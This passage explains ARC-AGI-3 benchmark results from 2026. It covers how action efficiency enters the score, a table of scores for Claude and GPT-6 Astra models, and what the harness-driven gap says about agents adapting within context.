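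According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games. The score depends on both whether an agent succeeds and how many actions it takes compared with people, so a score of 0.50% doesn't mean that an agent solved one game in 200. An agent that eventually wins by trying almost everything also gets a low score, so the benchmark tests how efficiently an agent learns the rules.

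| Model and date | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The launch figure comes from an April revision of the foundation's paper, and the foundation published the later scores in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models because the standard harness doesn't depend on the provider. The 99.9% result came on the same day, so the difference between the two Astra scores comes from the harness, not from further progress by the model.

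These scores are strong evidence that an agent can adapt to an environment while its weights stay fixed. No single sequence of moves could solve games with different rules, and an agent scores high only if it finds each solution with few wasted actions. Results from early 2026 that showed agents failing almost completely in such games are out of date.

The scores don't show how the agents adapt. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is between different models, so it doesn't measure how much any one agent improves with experience. New training must have produced much of the rise, perhaps by teaching models to explore and to learn from their context. It may also have given them experience with similar games, or better habits for reading grids and testing controls. A habit such as trying every key once can be part of a behavioural prior and still help an agent learn from the results.

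The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores suggests that many failures on the standard harness came from how the record of the game was managed. The model could evidently solve nearly all the games efficiently when its context was in a more useful form. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect on their symbol maps when the harness added a summary of what the agent had already seen. The scores alone don't show which of OpenAI's features helped, or whether they helped by preserving old observations, removing distracting ones or doing part of the reasoning.

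It is also unclear how much the agents learned from rewards. In a game like this, most of the useful feedback is how the screen changes after each action, and an agent can learn what a key does long before it completes a level. It could therefore score well by working out the rules, even if it responded poorly to numerical ratings of its earlier attempts.
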